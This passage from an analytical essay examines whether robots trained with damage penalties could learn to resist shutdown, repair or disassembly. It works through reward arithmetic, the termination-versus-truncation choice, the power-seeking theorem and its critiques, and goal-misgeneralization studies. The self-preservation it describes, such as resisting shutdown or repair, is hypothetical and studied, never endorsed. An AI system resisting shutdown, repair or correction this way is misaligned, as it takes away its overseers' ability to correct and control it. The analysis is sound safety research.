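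A robot trained to avoid damage has a good reason to avoid losing motor power while standing, but not to avoid shutdown itself. Spot's motors end up off whether it sits down first or loses power while standing, and it drops only in the second case. If the robot learned to sit whenever it was warned that the power was about to go, it would delay the technician by a few seconds. That strictly counts as resistance, but Boston Dynamics builds the same delay into its recommended command. It would be a problem if the robot learned to avoid the fall some other way, such as by walking out of reach.

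### Grips, tiles and joints

A harmless grip can set off the withdrawal reflex of Babayeva's arm. Two half-cylinder pads cover each link, and each pad measures a single pressure without locating the contact. A hand around the link presses both pads, so a reflex that moved one pad away from the fingers would push the other into the palm. New or stronger contact during a withdrawal can change its path and duration. After withdrawing, the arm returns to its earlier position and resumes its task, so a technician who keeps hold of it might feel it pull more than once. The experiments used only one-finger presses, so the arm's response to a full grip can only be guessed.

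Earlier contact can make later contact register as pain. In Fukagawa and Matsumoto's skin, each frame that registers pain raises the sensitivity halfway from its current level to its maximum. Each frame without pain lowers it by only 0.5 per cent of its distance from the minimum, so the sensitivity takes about 139 pain-free frames to fall halfway back. If a technician presses the skin hard once and then works more gently, some of the gentler touches may also register as pain.

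Removing a tile from City University of Hong Kong's electronic skin takes hardly any force, but it stops the tile's regular pulse, which sets off the same alert as a cut. Fitting a new tile may not clear the alert at once. Slashdot's *Researchers Make 'Neuromorphic' Artificial Skin For Robots*, quoting Ars Technica, explains that each tile has its own identity code and that the operator has to update the record linking the code to a location. Until then, the old tile could still count as missing even if the new one works perfectly.

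The timing of the alerts could also mislead a robot that learns on the job. Because the pulses are more than a minute apart, an alert could come after the technician has moved on to something else. The alert could affect a learned policy only if the designers included it in the policy's input or subtracted points for it. If they subtracted points for every missing pulse, removing an undamaged tile for cleaning could lose the robot as many points as a cut.

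Replacing a worn joint looks even more like an injury. Someone grips the leg and pulls it apart, the joint's position reading disappears, and the leg can no longer carry weight. But a joint too worn to work already has what Electropedia calls a wear-out fault, and replacing the joint removes that fault. The replacement is not damage under Farrar's definition either, because the robot performs better afterwards.

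The sensor readings during the repair don't show this benefit, and the readings afterwards could also be misleading. Fukagawa and Matsumoto's network treats damage as a persistent departure from the normal readings in its training, and does not measure whether the departure is an improvement. Their experiments involved only skin, but a similar monitor trained on a robot with a worn knee might report the smooth new knee as damaged.

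Some repairs produce the hazard a sensor is meant to detect. ASME's *The Rise of Self-Healing Robots* describes a robot skin, from the engineer Markvicka's group, that detects damage and generates heat to reseal itself. A heat sensor with a fixed threshold next to the damage could register the repair as a burn.

### Software changes and disassembly

A technician can install new software over a wireless link without touching the robot. If the robot keeps running throughout, no joint bears an unexpected load and no signal drops out, so a policy trained on physical hazards has nothing to react to. The change can still be harmful, since a bad update might leave the robot unable to climb stairs. The standard term "failure" doesn't fit this case well. Electropedia's *failure* (2020) notes that the concept does not apply to items that consist only of software, so strictly speaking, a bad update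 can cause a failure of the robot but not of the policy file. If a robot did resist such an update, similarity to physical damage would be a poor explanation, and it would be better to look for an incentive to resist and for how the robot detected the update.

Disassembly has nearly every feature of a serious accident. Fourier's manual even tells operators to press the same emergency stop button when the robot needs maintenance or disassembly as when it is about to fall or has an electrical fault. If the policy received the button's state as an input, it would get the same reading before routine servicing and before real danger.

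After that, the technician removes the covers, unplugs the cables and unbolts the limbs. These steps can be identical whether the parts will be reassembled the next morning or shredded. Only the technician's plan differs, and no sensor on the robot measures it, so a policy that has learned from bodily readings to avoid one kind of disassembly will also avoid the other. If the parts instead go into other robots, they keep working but the original robot never runs again. Whether this counts as a loss of function depends on whether one is asking about the robot or its parts.

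*我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026), a Xinhua news report, describes a mandatory national standard for humanoid robots that China's industry ministry plans to draw up. The standard would require irreversible destruction of the data in scrapped robots. If those data include the learned policy, erasing them would permanently remove what the robot had learned to do. Erasure needs no force and could happen before disassembly, so the robot's body sensors might not detect the step that distinguishes scrapping from reuse.

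### Which events are really harmful

A robot has a sound reason to avoid an event that is likely to break a part or permanently remove a function. Examples include a power cut on a staircase and handling so careless that someone drops the robot. Scrapping fits this description more completely than anything else in the table. But designers use damage penalties to preserve hardware that the owner wants to keep, and an owner who scraps a robot no longer wants to keep it. A robot that resisted scrapping would be avoiding real harm, but it would not be serving the purpose its designers had in mind.

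A firm grip, a careful lift, a missing tile, a new joint and disassembly for reuse look harmful but are not. A robot that learned to avoid damage and then also avoided these events would be overgeneralizing. A designer would need to test for this even where the reward gave the robot no reason to resist.

Powering off a robot that has already sat down, or giving it a sound software update, does no harm and hardly looks harmful. Shutdown does stop the robot's activity, at least for a while. That isn't damage in any of the three meanings, but it could still affect the behavior of a robot whose training rewarded continued activity.

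## When a damage penalty makes staying on worthwhile

The explanation by incentive depends on four premises:

1. The policy acts as if it were maximizing expected future reward.
2. Carrying on brings more expected reward than the service event does.
3. The robot can do something that delays or prevents the event.
4. The policy has learned that doing so works, or it can work this out by planning.

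The calculations that follow assume that trained networks pursue reward, though whether they do is a separate question. Damage penalties most directly affect the comparison between carrying on and the service event, which can be calculated.

### Shutdown with and without a task

Suppose a robot earns 1.0 point per step for its work and loses an average of 0.3 points per step in damage penalties, for a net of 0.7. At a discount factor of 0.99, a reward that repeats forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100, times its value in a single step. Staying on is therefore worth 70 points, while shutdown is worth 0 because a robot that is off neither earns nor loses points.

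Without the task reward, the robot still loses 0.3 points per step, so staying on is worth −30 and shutdown is better. Shutdown is the same in both cases, so which option is better depends on whether the total expected reward from staying on is above or below zero.

A robot that loses power while standing may fall. If it loses 20 points for the fall, the working robot would score 90 points more by staying on than by shutting down. The idle robot still does better by shutting down, since it would lose 30 points by staying on. But if its surroundings are safer and it loses only 0.1 points per step, it would lose 10 points by staying on and 20 by shutting down, so it has a reason to stay on even without a task. If it can sit down first without losing points, it loses nothing by shutting down, which is again better than staying on.

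These figures don't yet show what damage training contributes, because a matched robot without it may also have an incentive to stay on. Let T be the expected discounted total of task reward and D the expected discounted total of damage penalties, each counted either for carrying on or for the service event and everything after it. Then:

reason to carry on = [T(carry on) − T(event)] + [D(event) − D(carry on)]

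If the matched robot does the same work, only the task bracket applies to it, so the damage bracket is the effect of the penalties. A harmless shutdown brings no penalties, so D(event) is zero and the damage bracket can't be positive. The matched robot would lose 100 points by shutting down, and the damage-trained robot would lose only 70. Damage penalties therefore give a robot more reason to carry on only when the service event would bring more of them than carrying on would.

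### Repair and patience

A repair lowers the robot's reward now and raises it later. Suppose the repair takes ten steps, during which the robot does no work and loses 2 points per step because of the technician's handling. Afterwards its damage penalty falls from 0.3 to 0.1 per step, so its net reward rises from 0.7 to 0.9 per step. At a discount factor of 0.99, the handling subtracts about 19 points. Working in good repair is worth 90 points, or about 81 after the ten-step delay. The repair is therefore worth about 62 points in total, compared with 70 for carrying on without it, so the robot has an incentive to resist repair.

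At a discount factor of 0.999, carrying on is worth 700 points and the repair about 871. The handling still subtracts only about 20 points, while the lower damage rate after repair counts over a much longer future, so the robot has an incentive to accept the repair. The incentive switches from avoiding repair to accepting it at a discount factor of about 0.993.

| Case | Discount factor | Carrying on | Service event | Better choice | Added by damage penalties to the reason for carrying on |
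|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown, working robot | 0.99 | 70 | 0 | Carry on | −30 |
| Shutdown, idle robot | 0.99 | −30 | 0 | Shut down | −30 |
| Shutdown with a fall, working robot | 0.99 | 70 | −20 | Carry on | −10 |
| Shutdown with a fall, idle robot | 0.99 | −30 | −20 | Shut down | −10 |
| The same in safer surroundings | 0.99 | −10 | −20 | Carry on | +10 |
| Repair, working robot | 0.99 | 70 | 62 | Carry on | −2 |
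| Repair, working robot | 0.999 | 700 | 871 | Repair | −181 |

The matched robot has a mild reason to resist repair at both discount factors, because it loses about ten steps of work and gains nothing from lower damage penalties. In these examples, damage training makes repair more acceptable, but that depends on the handling penalty. If the technician's grip carried a penalty of 3 points per step instead of 2, then at a discount factor of 0.99 the damage penalties would add nearly 8 points to the incentive to carry on, and damage training would make the robot more resistant to repair.

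The length of a step matters as much as the discount factor. If each step lasts a minute, the repair in the example takes ten minutes, which is realistic. For the Go1, ten minutes is 30,000 steps, so rewards after the repair count for practically nothing at either discount factor. A policy trained on that timescale could learn from the reward lost during handling but not from the reward gained with a new joint.

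A robot that can't prevent a repair may still gain by delaying it. In the example at 0.99, a delay of 100 steps raises the total from 62 to about 67. *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022) describes similar behavior in a legged robot that received its main reward at the end of each episode and received penalties along the way, which were larger when it walked. The robot learned to wait until the last moment and then run to the target, because discounting makes a later penalty smaller. The experiment didn't involve repair, so it is only indirect evidence that a robot might delay one.

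### Death at zero reward

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves a general version of the point about sign. Its theorems concern AIμ, a relative of Hutter's AIXI that knows from the start exactly how its environment behaves. The paper defines death as the point after which the agent receives no more observations or rewards. For an agent that maximizes reward, it shows that death is equivalent to entering a state the agent can never leave, where the reward is always 0.

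AIμ never takes an action that leads to certain, immediate death if no reward is negative and some other action is worth more than zero. If every reward is negative, it takes such an action whenever it can. Lowering every reward by 1, from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0, therefore turns death from the worst possible outcome into the best. This doesn't affect the choice between two lives that both last forever, because it lowers the value of each by the same amount.

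The theorems apply only when all rewards have the same sign, but most robots receive both positive and negative rewards. AIμ also has knowledge that no robot has, whereas AIXI has to learn from experience. Martin and colleagues show that AIXI eventually assigns zero probability to dying on the course it actually follows, because it can only observe its own survival. It may still treat some untried action as deadly. A robot that learned only from its own uninterrupted operation would have the same gap in its experience. In simulation, by contrast, the training algorithm processes thousands of episodes that end, and it has to assign each ending a value.

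### Two ways to end an episode

Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits*, a guide to the training toolkit Gymnasium, distinguishes two kinds of ending. *Termination* means that the robot has reached a final state that belongs to the task itself, such as a fall or success. *Truncation* means that something outside the task has cut the episode short, usually a time limit. After a termination the algorithm assumes that no more reward will come. After a truncation it assumes that reward would have continued, and fills in the missing part with its own value estimate. If r is the reward in the last step and V is the value estimate for the state in which the episode stopped, the algorithm trains its estimate for the state before that towards one of two targets:

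- termination: r
- truncation: r + γV

The working robot earns 0.7 in its last step, and V is 70. If its designers treat a shutdown as truncation, the target is 0.7 + 0.99 × 70, or 70, so the shutdown doesn't reduce the robot's expected reward. If they treat it as termination, the target is only 0.7. The robot then loses nearly all its expected reward, so training would assign a high value to any action that postponed the shutdown.

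Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much this choice affects behaviour. They trained a simulated one-legged robot in episodes of only 200 steps and treated the time limit as truncation. It learned to hop for at least a million steps, about two hours. In another test, they treated the limit as a real ending and told the robot how much time was left. It learned to throw itself forward just before the end to gain distance, and would have fallen if the simulation had continued. A robot might likewise stop protecting itself just before a shutdown if it could sense the shutdown coming and its training ignored everything that happened afterwards.

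A person pressing the off switch looks like truncation under the toolkit's definitions, since the cause lies outside the task. But termination describes the robot's future more accurately, because a robot that is off stops earning reward. Treating shutdown as termination, rather than truncation, creates an incentive to resist it.

Programmers can also make this choice by accident. In July 2022, only one of the top four tutorials that Google returned for a common training algorithm handled the two kinds of ending correctly, according to Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*. The usual mistake, according to Pardo and colleagues, is to treat a time limit as termination. That alone wouldn't teach a robot to resist, because nothing it does can postpone a fixed time limit. The mistake matters more when the robot's own movements affect when the episode ends. *Light-Loco-Parkour*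 (2026) carefully separates such cases. The episode ends as a time-out, with no loss of value, when the robot nears the edge of its practice terrain, and as a failure when contact on its torso exceeds 1 newton.

### Paying the robot to survive

Damage penalties can work against self-preservation. If a robot mostly loses points and a fall ends the episode, it can limit its losses by falling early. Hämäläinen, Toikka and colleagues (2019) demonstrated this in *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes*, using a controller that had to balance a simulated pendulum upright. The controller lost points for tilt and effort, and the episode ended if the pendulum tipped too far. They found a false solution in which the controller drove the pendulum over instead of balancing it. They wrote that the danger of combining early endings with negative rewards had received too little emphasis.

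The same thing happens with humanoids. Zhao, Cathomen and colleagues (2026) describe *AGILE*, a training system tested on two humanoid robots. They warn that an agent "prefers dying over continuing" when it expects negative reward and the penalty for dying is too small. They call such an agent "suicidal" and advise engineers to check whether the average episode length drops to almost nothing.

Designers usually respond by rewarding the robot for every step it survives, or by penalizing it heavily when an episode terminates. *HuMBLE* (2026) gives a humanoid a constant reward per step, partly to keep its total reward positive. *TAGA* (2026) gives its "alive" reward a weight of 3.0 and ends the episode if anything but a foot touches the surroundings or if a footfall jolts the hip too hard. *RuN* (2025), which trains a Unitree G1, combines an alive reward of 1.0 with a termination penalty of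 200. The four-legged robot in *Learning Quadruped Locomotion Using Differentiable Simulation* (2024) receives only negative rewards in normal operation, plus a penalty of 200 when it falls. Its designers found that without this penalty, training could get stuck on a poor solution.

These corrections can reverse the idle robot's incentive. Without them, it loses 0.3 points per step, so it does better by shutting down. An alive reward of 0.5 turns that loss into a gain of 0.2 per step, which makes staying on worth 20 points. A termination penalty of 200 has a similar effect even though every step still loses points, because the robot loses only 30 points by staying on. The penalty would deter shutdown only if training treated shutdown as a termination, or if the network responded to shutdown and termination in the same way.

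So damage penalties reduce the value of staying on, but they also lead designers to add rewards that raise it again, sometimes by more. Pardo and colleagues observed that one version of the hopping robot learned to stay in place and collect the alive reward instead of hopping. It had trouble learning to hop because it treated the time limit as an ending but couldn't tell how much time was left.

Zhao and colleagues replace the hand-tuned termination penalty with a formula. They add the value estimate back at every ending, as in truncation. They then subtract 5 points if the ending is bad, such as a fall, add 5 if it is good, and change nothing if it is neutral. In five training runs of a robot learning to stand up, this gave fewer bad endings and more consistent results than a tuned penalty. The formula makes a bad ending worse than carrying on, even for a robot that expects to lose points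 at every step. An engineer who labelled emergency stops bad would therefore give every robot trained this way a reason to avoid them.

*CaT* (2024), short for "constraints as terminations", treats damage as a partial termination. A robot that exceeds a limit, such as one on joint torque, loses a fraction δ of its present and future reward. If δ is 0.2, a violation removes a fifth of that reward. A shutdown coded as termination removes all future reward, so in training it looks like the most severe violation possible.

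Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, apply this method to a simulated four-legged robot with an arm. They want self-preserving behaviour because nobody could rescue a damaged robot on the Moon. They also point out that the method weakens penalties just when the robot is doing something wrong. The algorithm multiplies the reward by 1 − δ, so a penalty of 1 point shrinks to 0.2 when δ is 0.8 and disappears when δ is 1. They therefore make every term in the reward zero or positive, so that the robot earns less for wasteful or unstable movement instead of losing points. In their tests, the robot broke none of its hard limits. But if no reward is ever negative, no outcome can be worse than the end of reward, and under that condition Martin's idealized agent always avoids death.

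### A theorem about new situations

The calculations so far have used the designer's reward, but a network may have learned a different goal that fitted the training equally well. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, asked how many of those goals would lead an agent to avoid shutdown in a new situation.

Krakovna and Kramar represent a goal as a number of reward points for each state. Training rules out every goal under which some other available behaviour would have earned the agent more points in training. The goals that remain form the *training-compatible goal set*. In these goals, a state that never occurred in training can have any number of points. Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent's goal is drawn at random from the set.

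The agent then enters a new state, where it can shut down or do something else. Shutting down leads to a final state that gives its points once. Some of the other states are *recurrent*, meaning the agent can keep returning to them and collect their points each time.

The proof works by swapping rewards. Suppose a goal gives 150 points for being shut down and 1 point per step for standing still. At a discount factor of 0.99, standing still forever is worth 100, so shutdown is better. If the two numbers are swapped, standing still forever is worth 15,000 and shutdown is worth 1. The swapped goal fits the training just as well as the original, because neither state occurred in training. If there are n suitable recurrent states, each goal that favours shutdown has n different swapped versions that favour avoiding it, so at least n/(n + 1) of the goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown. With nine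 such states, that is at least 90 per cent.

Krakovna and Kramar list six simplifying assumptions that the result depends on: the agent learns a goal, this goal is drawn at random from the compatible set, there are finitely many states and actions, rewards are never negative, the discount factor is high, and the agent can't get back from the new situation to any state it knew in training.

The last of these seldom fits a service visit. A robot that breaks away from a technician can go back to walking, and its goal has to fit how it walked throughout training, so the swaps can no longer be made freely. The robot still has an incentive to resist if walking earns positive reward overall, because going back to it is then worth more than a shutdown that earns zero. This argument doesn't require counting goals.

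### What penalties do to the theorem

For a robot trained with damage penalties, the assumption that rewards are never negative matters most. Swapping works because positive rewards add up when repeated, but negative rewards add up too. Suppose the robot gets −1 for each step it stands still and −2 once for being shut down. Standing still forever is then worth −100 and shutdown −2. If the two rewards are swapped, standing still is worth −200 and shutdown −1, so shutdown is better in both cases.

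If every state the robot can reach carries a penalty, shutting down is better than staying on however the penalties are arranged, provided that the discount factor is close enough to 1. As the discount factor approaches 1, the total penalty for staying on grows without limit, while the penalty for shutdown stays the same. No goals then lead the robot to avoid shutdown, rather than a majority of them.

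The result changes again if the robot can rest without penalty. Suppose it loses 5 points for lying down and nothing for staying there. Staying on then loses it 5 points in total, whatever the discount factor. The robot therefore has a reason to avoid shutdown if shutdown means a fall that loses it 20 points, but a reason to accept shutdown if it carries no penalty. The theorem's majority in favour of staying on can also return. Suppose the robot can immediately take up and hold any of n postures, and exactly one of the n + 1 states (the postures and shutdown) carries no penalty. If each state is equally likely to be that one, staying on is better in n of the n + 1 cases.

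Resting states that incur little penalty are common in simulation. In the pendulum study by Hämäläinen and colleagues, one false solution was to let the pendulum hang down and make no effort. They compare this to a simulated humanoid lying on the ground, which designers often get by accident when they penalize effort too heavily.

*On Reward Function for Survival* (Yoshida, 2016) describes an agent that learned to survive without ever receiving a positive reward. Its reward was the logarithm of its chance of surviving the next step, and the logarithm of a probability is never above zero. The agent moved around a grid of nine squares, where it had to find food to keep its battery near 60 per cent and avoid a poison. Agents that acted at random couldn't survive for more than 25 steps. The trained agent lived longer and ate no poison in tests, probably because a battery at 60 per cent carried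 no penalty, while the routes to death carried large ones. The penalty was 1.6 points per step for a battery at 20 per cent and about 0.7 for poison.

A designer who trains a robot only with penalties also can't be sure that it has learned a goal with only negative rewards. If no training episode ever terminates, adding the same amount to the reward for every state doesn't change which behaviour is best. A goal that gives every state a positive reward then fits the training exactly as well as the original penalties, but a robot with that goal would respond to the off switch in the opposite way. The designer can distinguish the two goals only through training in which the robot's behaviour affects when its reward ends.

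### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad criticized this kind of argument in two 2026 papers. Both are about whether AI could cause an existential catastrophe, a much larger claim than that a robot might pull its leg away from a mechanic. They are still relevant here because he challenges the step from counting goals to predicting behaviour.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, challenges an earlier theorem by Turner and colleagues, whose work Krakovna and Kramar build on. In that theorem, agents tend to avoid shutdown because it is a single state with no way out, while other choices keep many states open. Thorstad proposes replacing shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave. By the same counting, most goals should now favour entering Dreamland. If that is right, the problem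 is easy to solve. If a sensible agent would instead treat Dreamland much like being switched off, the number of states was never a good guide to its behaviour. Thorstad adds that an agent acts on the goal it has, so facts about rearranged versions of that goal are little help in predicting what it will do.

This is a strong objection to using the n/(n + 1) figure as a forecast, but it doesn't affect the worked examples, which use one known reward and don't count goals. The working robot loses 70 points by shutting down whether "off" is one state or a thousand, as long as each is worth zero. An engineer who knows the reward, and has reason to think the robot learned something close to it, can compare the totals for shutting down and staying on without using the theorem.

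In the other paper, *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) rejects the assumption that every training-compatible goal is equally likely. For example, someone who finds an unattended albino snake for the first time could steal it, kill it or use it to frighten children. Those extra options hardly reduce the chance that the person will walk away, because what people learn about theft carries over to new animals. Thorstad argues that advanced AI systems also learn general features of situations, so an agent can work out from familiar cases that it should honour a shutdown request in an unfamiliar one.

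Krakovna and Kramar call random selection a simplification and ask for research that relaxes it. Their counting can also handle goals that are not equally likely. If training makes each goal that favours shutdown k times as likely as each of its swapped versions, the agent avoids shutdown with probability at least n/(n + k). With nine recurrent states (n = 9), this minimum falls from 90 per cent when k is 1 to 50 per cent when k is 9 and 10 per cent when k is 81. The disagreement is then about the size of k, which nobody has measured for a robot.

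Thorstad's evidence that k is large comes mainly from language models, which were trained on a great deal of text about theft and requests. Thorstad also suggests that an agent may accept shutdown when asked, even if it would otherwise prefer to stay on, much as a dog drops something it has picked up when told to. Unlike the dog, the Go1 can't detect the command, because its policy has no input for shutdown requests. Thorstad accepts that present training may include little experience of shutdown requests and that adding more could improve safety, but denies that the theorem shows this.

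Thorstad's main point, that agents carry learned features over to new situations, can also explain why a robot might resist shutdown. If losing power resembles sitting down, which the robot has done safely many times, the robot may accept it. If being tipped over by a technician resembles a fall, the robot may resist because of what it learned from similar cases, which is also why Thorstad expects a person to leave the snake alone.

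## What a network learns from examples of damage

The explanation by similarity depends on the rule the network has learned for recognizing damage. Designers supply examples of damage instead of writing the rule themselves, and any rule that separates those examples from the rest of the training data works equally well until the robot encounters something new.

### Four rules that fit the same training

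Imagine a robot arm that shares a workbench with people. In its simulated training, a person sometimes crushes one of its links. Every time, the pressure on a skin pad passes its limit, a hand is around the link, a joint stops working and the episode ends. Nobody in the simulation touches the arm gently, and nothing else harms it. The arm loses points for each crushing and learns to pull away as the hand closes. At least four rules would produce that movement:

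- the sensor rule: avoid high sensor readings
- the people rule: avoid people gripping or opening the body
- the function rule: avoid losing function
- the activity rule: avoid anything that ends activity

The arm can't directly sense its future function or the end of an episode, so the function and activity rules would have to rely on signs that precede them. Suppose the policy receives one message when a joint is about to fail and another when the whole arm is about to stop, and both messages came before every crushing in training. The four rules then predict different responses to service events.

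| Service event | Sensor rule | People rule | Function rule | Activity rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote power-off, announced by the stop message | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts, if it treats the pause as temporary | Resists |
| Gentle handling with the power on | Accepts | Resists | Accepts | Accepts |
| Remote modification that disables one joint, announced by the joint message | Accepts | Accepts | Resists | Accepts |
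| Disassembly by hand, with the power on at first | Resists once tools press hard | Resists | Resists once a joint is about to fail | Resists once the arm is about to stop |

An engineer who saw the arm resist disassembly would learn very little about which rule it had picked up, because all four rules predict some resistance. Resistance to a mechanic's firm grip is also ambiguous, because the grip involves both high pressure and a person. Gentle handling by a mechanic is a more informative test, because only the people rule predicts that the arm will resist it.

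The activity rule and the explanation by incentive can both predict resistance to a remote power-off, but their predictions differ for an arm that loses more points than it gains while running. Such an arm would score better by shutting down, so it has no incentive to resist. Under the activity rule, it could still have learned to avoid endings if every training episode ended with the arm being crushed.

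Some robots could not learn all four rules. The Go1 never encountered people in training, so it could not have learned the people rule. It also had no pressure readings, so its version of the sensor rule would concern sudden tilts and joints that move without a command.

Some designers deliberately build in a rule to avoid people. *Preliminary Prototyping of Avoidance Behaviors Triggered by a User's Physical Approach* (2025) proposes a robot with a "dislike" level that rises when a user approaches it physically and decays over time. How fast the level rises depends on the user's relationship to the robot. When the level passes a set threshold, the robot avoids the user, for example by pushing them away. The designers intended this behavior, so it isn't overgeneralization, but an observer might not be able to tell it from avoidance of people that a robot learned.

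A robot can avoid collisions without having a rule about them. The robot in Kruusmaa, Gavshin and Eppendahl (2007) follows a principle of reversibility, which favours actions it can undo, and it avoids collisions as a result. The same principle could in theory lead a robot to avoid shutdown, since it usually can't switch itself back on.

### The agent that ran past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first demonstrations that trained agents can competently follow an unintended rule. The researchers used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and carried on to the end. Going right and getting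 the coin had earned the same reward in every training level, and the network had learned to go right.

A success rate can hide this kind of failure. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends, not that it was partly aiming for the coin. Similarly, if technicians manage to service a robot in most trials, it may have learned to accept servicing, or it may just be bad at getting away from them.

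Langosco and colleagues also found that the policy and the value estimate had learned different things. The value estimate was highest when the agent was next to the wall at the end of the level, and the coin's presence made no noticeable difference to it. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent went straight through it in all 114 trials instead of staying where the estimate was highest. An engineer therefore can't rely on a robot's value estimate to predict how the robot will act around a technician. The estimate might fall sharply when a toolbox comes into view while the robot's behavior stays the same, or the reverse.

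When just 2 per cent of the training levels had randomly placed coins, agents were much more likely to go for the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could then find coins anywhere in the level. So a network can learn the intended rule if training includes cases where the unintended one fails. For the arm on the workbench, these cases could include gentle touches by people and hard knocks from objects.

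Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn substitutes that are easier to learn than the intended goal, for example because they depend on simpler features or receive more frequent feedback. By that reasoning, the sensor rule is a strong candidate for the arm, because pad pressure is already one of the policy's inputs. The function rule is harder to learn because the network would have to infer function from several signs.

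However, it is difficult to say in general which features are easy to learn. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. In a later study with different mazes and objects, shape usually mattered more.

### Predicting what an agent will pursue

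In that later study, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to predict such choices from an agent's training history. Each agent learned to find an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, in small mazes. It earned 1 point for reaching the object, which ended the episode, and lost 0.1 points for every other step. They trained 12 agents on one object each, then trained copies of each agent on one of eight second objects. This produced 96 more agents, and the main analysis used all 108.

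The researchers then put two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. The objects came in 24 combinations of colour and shape, some of them new to the agents, and pairing them made 276 test environments. Each agent had 100 attempts in each environment.

The agents chose between objects fairly consistently, although training had never required them to choose. Brown and Young used three quarters of the object pairs to give each object a score for each agent, much like a chess rating. Leaving out near ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in 89.73 per cent of the remaining pairs. This figure is an average over 298 agents, including 190 whose training mazes could also contain a distracting object.

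Some features were more *salient* than others, meaning they had more influence on which new objects an agent pursued. Crosses had the most influence, and black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, had the least. Early goals also persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds.

Early goals could also block later ones. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross, apparently because pursuing red things already worked. If robots learn in a similar way, a robot that first learned to avoid hard contact might still avoid it to some extent after training in calm handling.

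Brown and Young's method for predicting these preferences is called *latent policy gradients*. It replaces an agent's 4.8 million network parameters with ten hidden numbers, one for each colour and shape, and simulates how training would change them:

1. A table of weights, the same for every agent, converts the hidden numbers into a value for each colour and shape.
2. The value of an object, v, is the value of its colour plus the value of its shape. If it is the only object in the maze, the predicted chance that the agent reaches it is eᵛ/(1 + eᵛ).
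3. To simulate a stage of training, the method changes the hidden numbers in 100 small steps that make the agent more likely to reach its goal. An extra term keeps that chance from rising all the way to certainty.
4. If there is a second stage, it starts from the numbers that the first stage produced.
5. The method compares its predictions with what the real agents did and adjusts its 57 shared settings to improve the fit.

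The fitted settings give a similarity score for any two features, which can be used to work out how far a preference spreads. For an agent that starts with no preferences and trains fully on one goal:

value of new object ÷ value of goal = similarity of new object to goal ÷ similarity of goal to itself

The similarity of two objects is the sum of the scores for every pairing of their features. For a red cross with itself, the scores are 4.516 for red with red, 8.882 for cross with cross, and −0.414 for red with cross, which counts twice. The total is 12.570. The total for a blue cross and a red cross is 7.866, so the blue cross gets 63 per cent of the red cross's value, while a red diamond gets only 29 per cent. An agent trained on a red cross therefore learns mainly to value crosses.

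Suppose the arm's avoidance followed the same formula and numbers, with "hand" in place of "cross" and "high pressure" in place of "red". A person's gentle touch would then cause 63 per cent as much avoidance as a crushing hand, and a hard squeeze from a mechanical clamp only 29 per cent as much. The arm would be following something close to the people rule, although its designers had meant to penalize pressure. Nobody has measured these similarities for a real robot.

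The method correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.71 per cent of the pairs that weren't near ties. A version that used only the last stage of training was correct for 77.28 per cent, and one that used both stages but ignored their order was correct for 87.10 per cent. Early training therefore matters, but in most cases the order of the stages matters much less.

These results may not apply to damage. Brown and Young used one type of network, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, and trained each agent only once. More importantly, their agents were seeking objects, not avoiding hazards. An agent that gets better at seeking something meets it more often and can keep refining what it has learned, whereas an agent that gets better at avoiding a hazard meets it less often, so mistakes about what counts as the hazard may go uncorrected.

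### How avoidance spreads in people and animals

In 1987, the psychologist Roger Shepard proposed a universal law of generalization for people and animals. It states that the tendency to treat a new stimulus like a familiar one falls exponentially with the psychological distance between them, meaning how different they seem to the person or animal rather than how much they differ physically. For a robot trained to avoid damage, the corresponding distance would depend on what its network had learned to distinguish, so two lifts that look identical to a technician could be far apart by this measure.

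Norbury, Robbins and Seymour (2018), in *Value generalization in human avoidance learning*, measured this for avoidance in people. In a laboratory, 26 volunteers saw flower-like shapes that varied in spikiness. Some shapes were safe, but others usually led to a painful electric shock unless the volunteer pressed an escape button. Every five presses led to one extra shock later. Another 482 people did a similar task online, where they lost 10 cents instead of getting a shock.

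A few harmless shapes looked similar to the dangerous ones. For the laboratory group, the researchers adjusted the harmless ones so that each volunteer could tell them from the dangerous shapes 75 per cent of the time.

| Group | Safe shapes avoided | Similar but harmless shapes avoided | Dangerous shapes avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 4% | 22% | 82% |
| Online | 28% | 63% | 83% |

In the laboratory, avoidance was 78 points higher for dangerous shapes than for safe ones. For the similar shapes it was 18 points higher than for safe ones, or 23 per cent of that gap. The corresponding figure online was 64 per cent. The online volunteers may have had more trouble telling the shapes apart on their own screens, or may have paid less attention.

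Confusion alone could account for the laboratory average. If volunteers mistook a similar shape for a dangerous one a quarter of the time, they would avoid it 0.25 × 82 + 0.75 × 4, or about 24 per cent of the time. Norbury and colleagues therefore compared several mathematical models of the volunteers' choices. The best one included confusion, but also allowed what volunteers had learned about one shape to affect how they responded to shapes they could tell apart from it.

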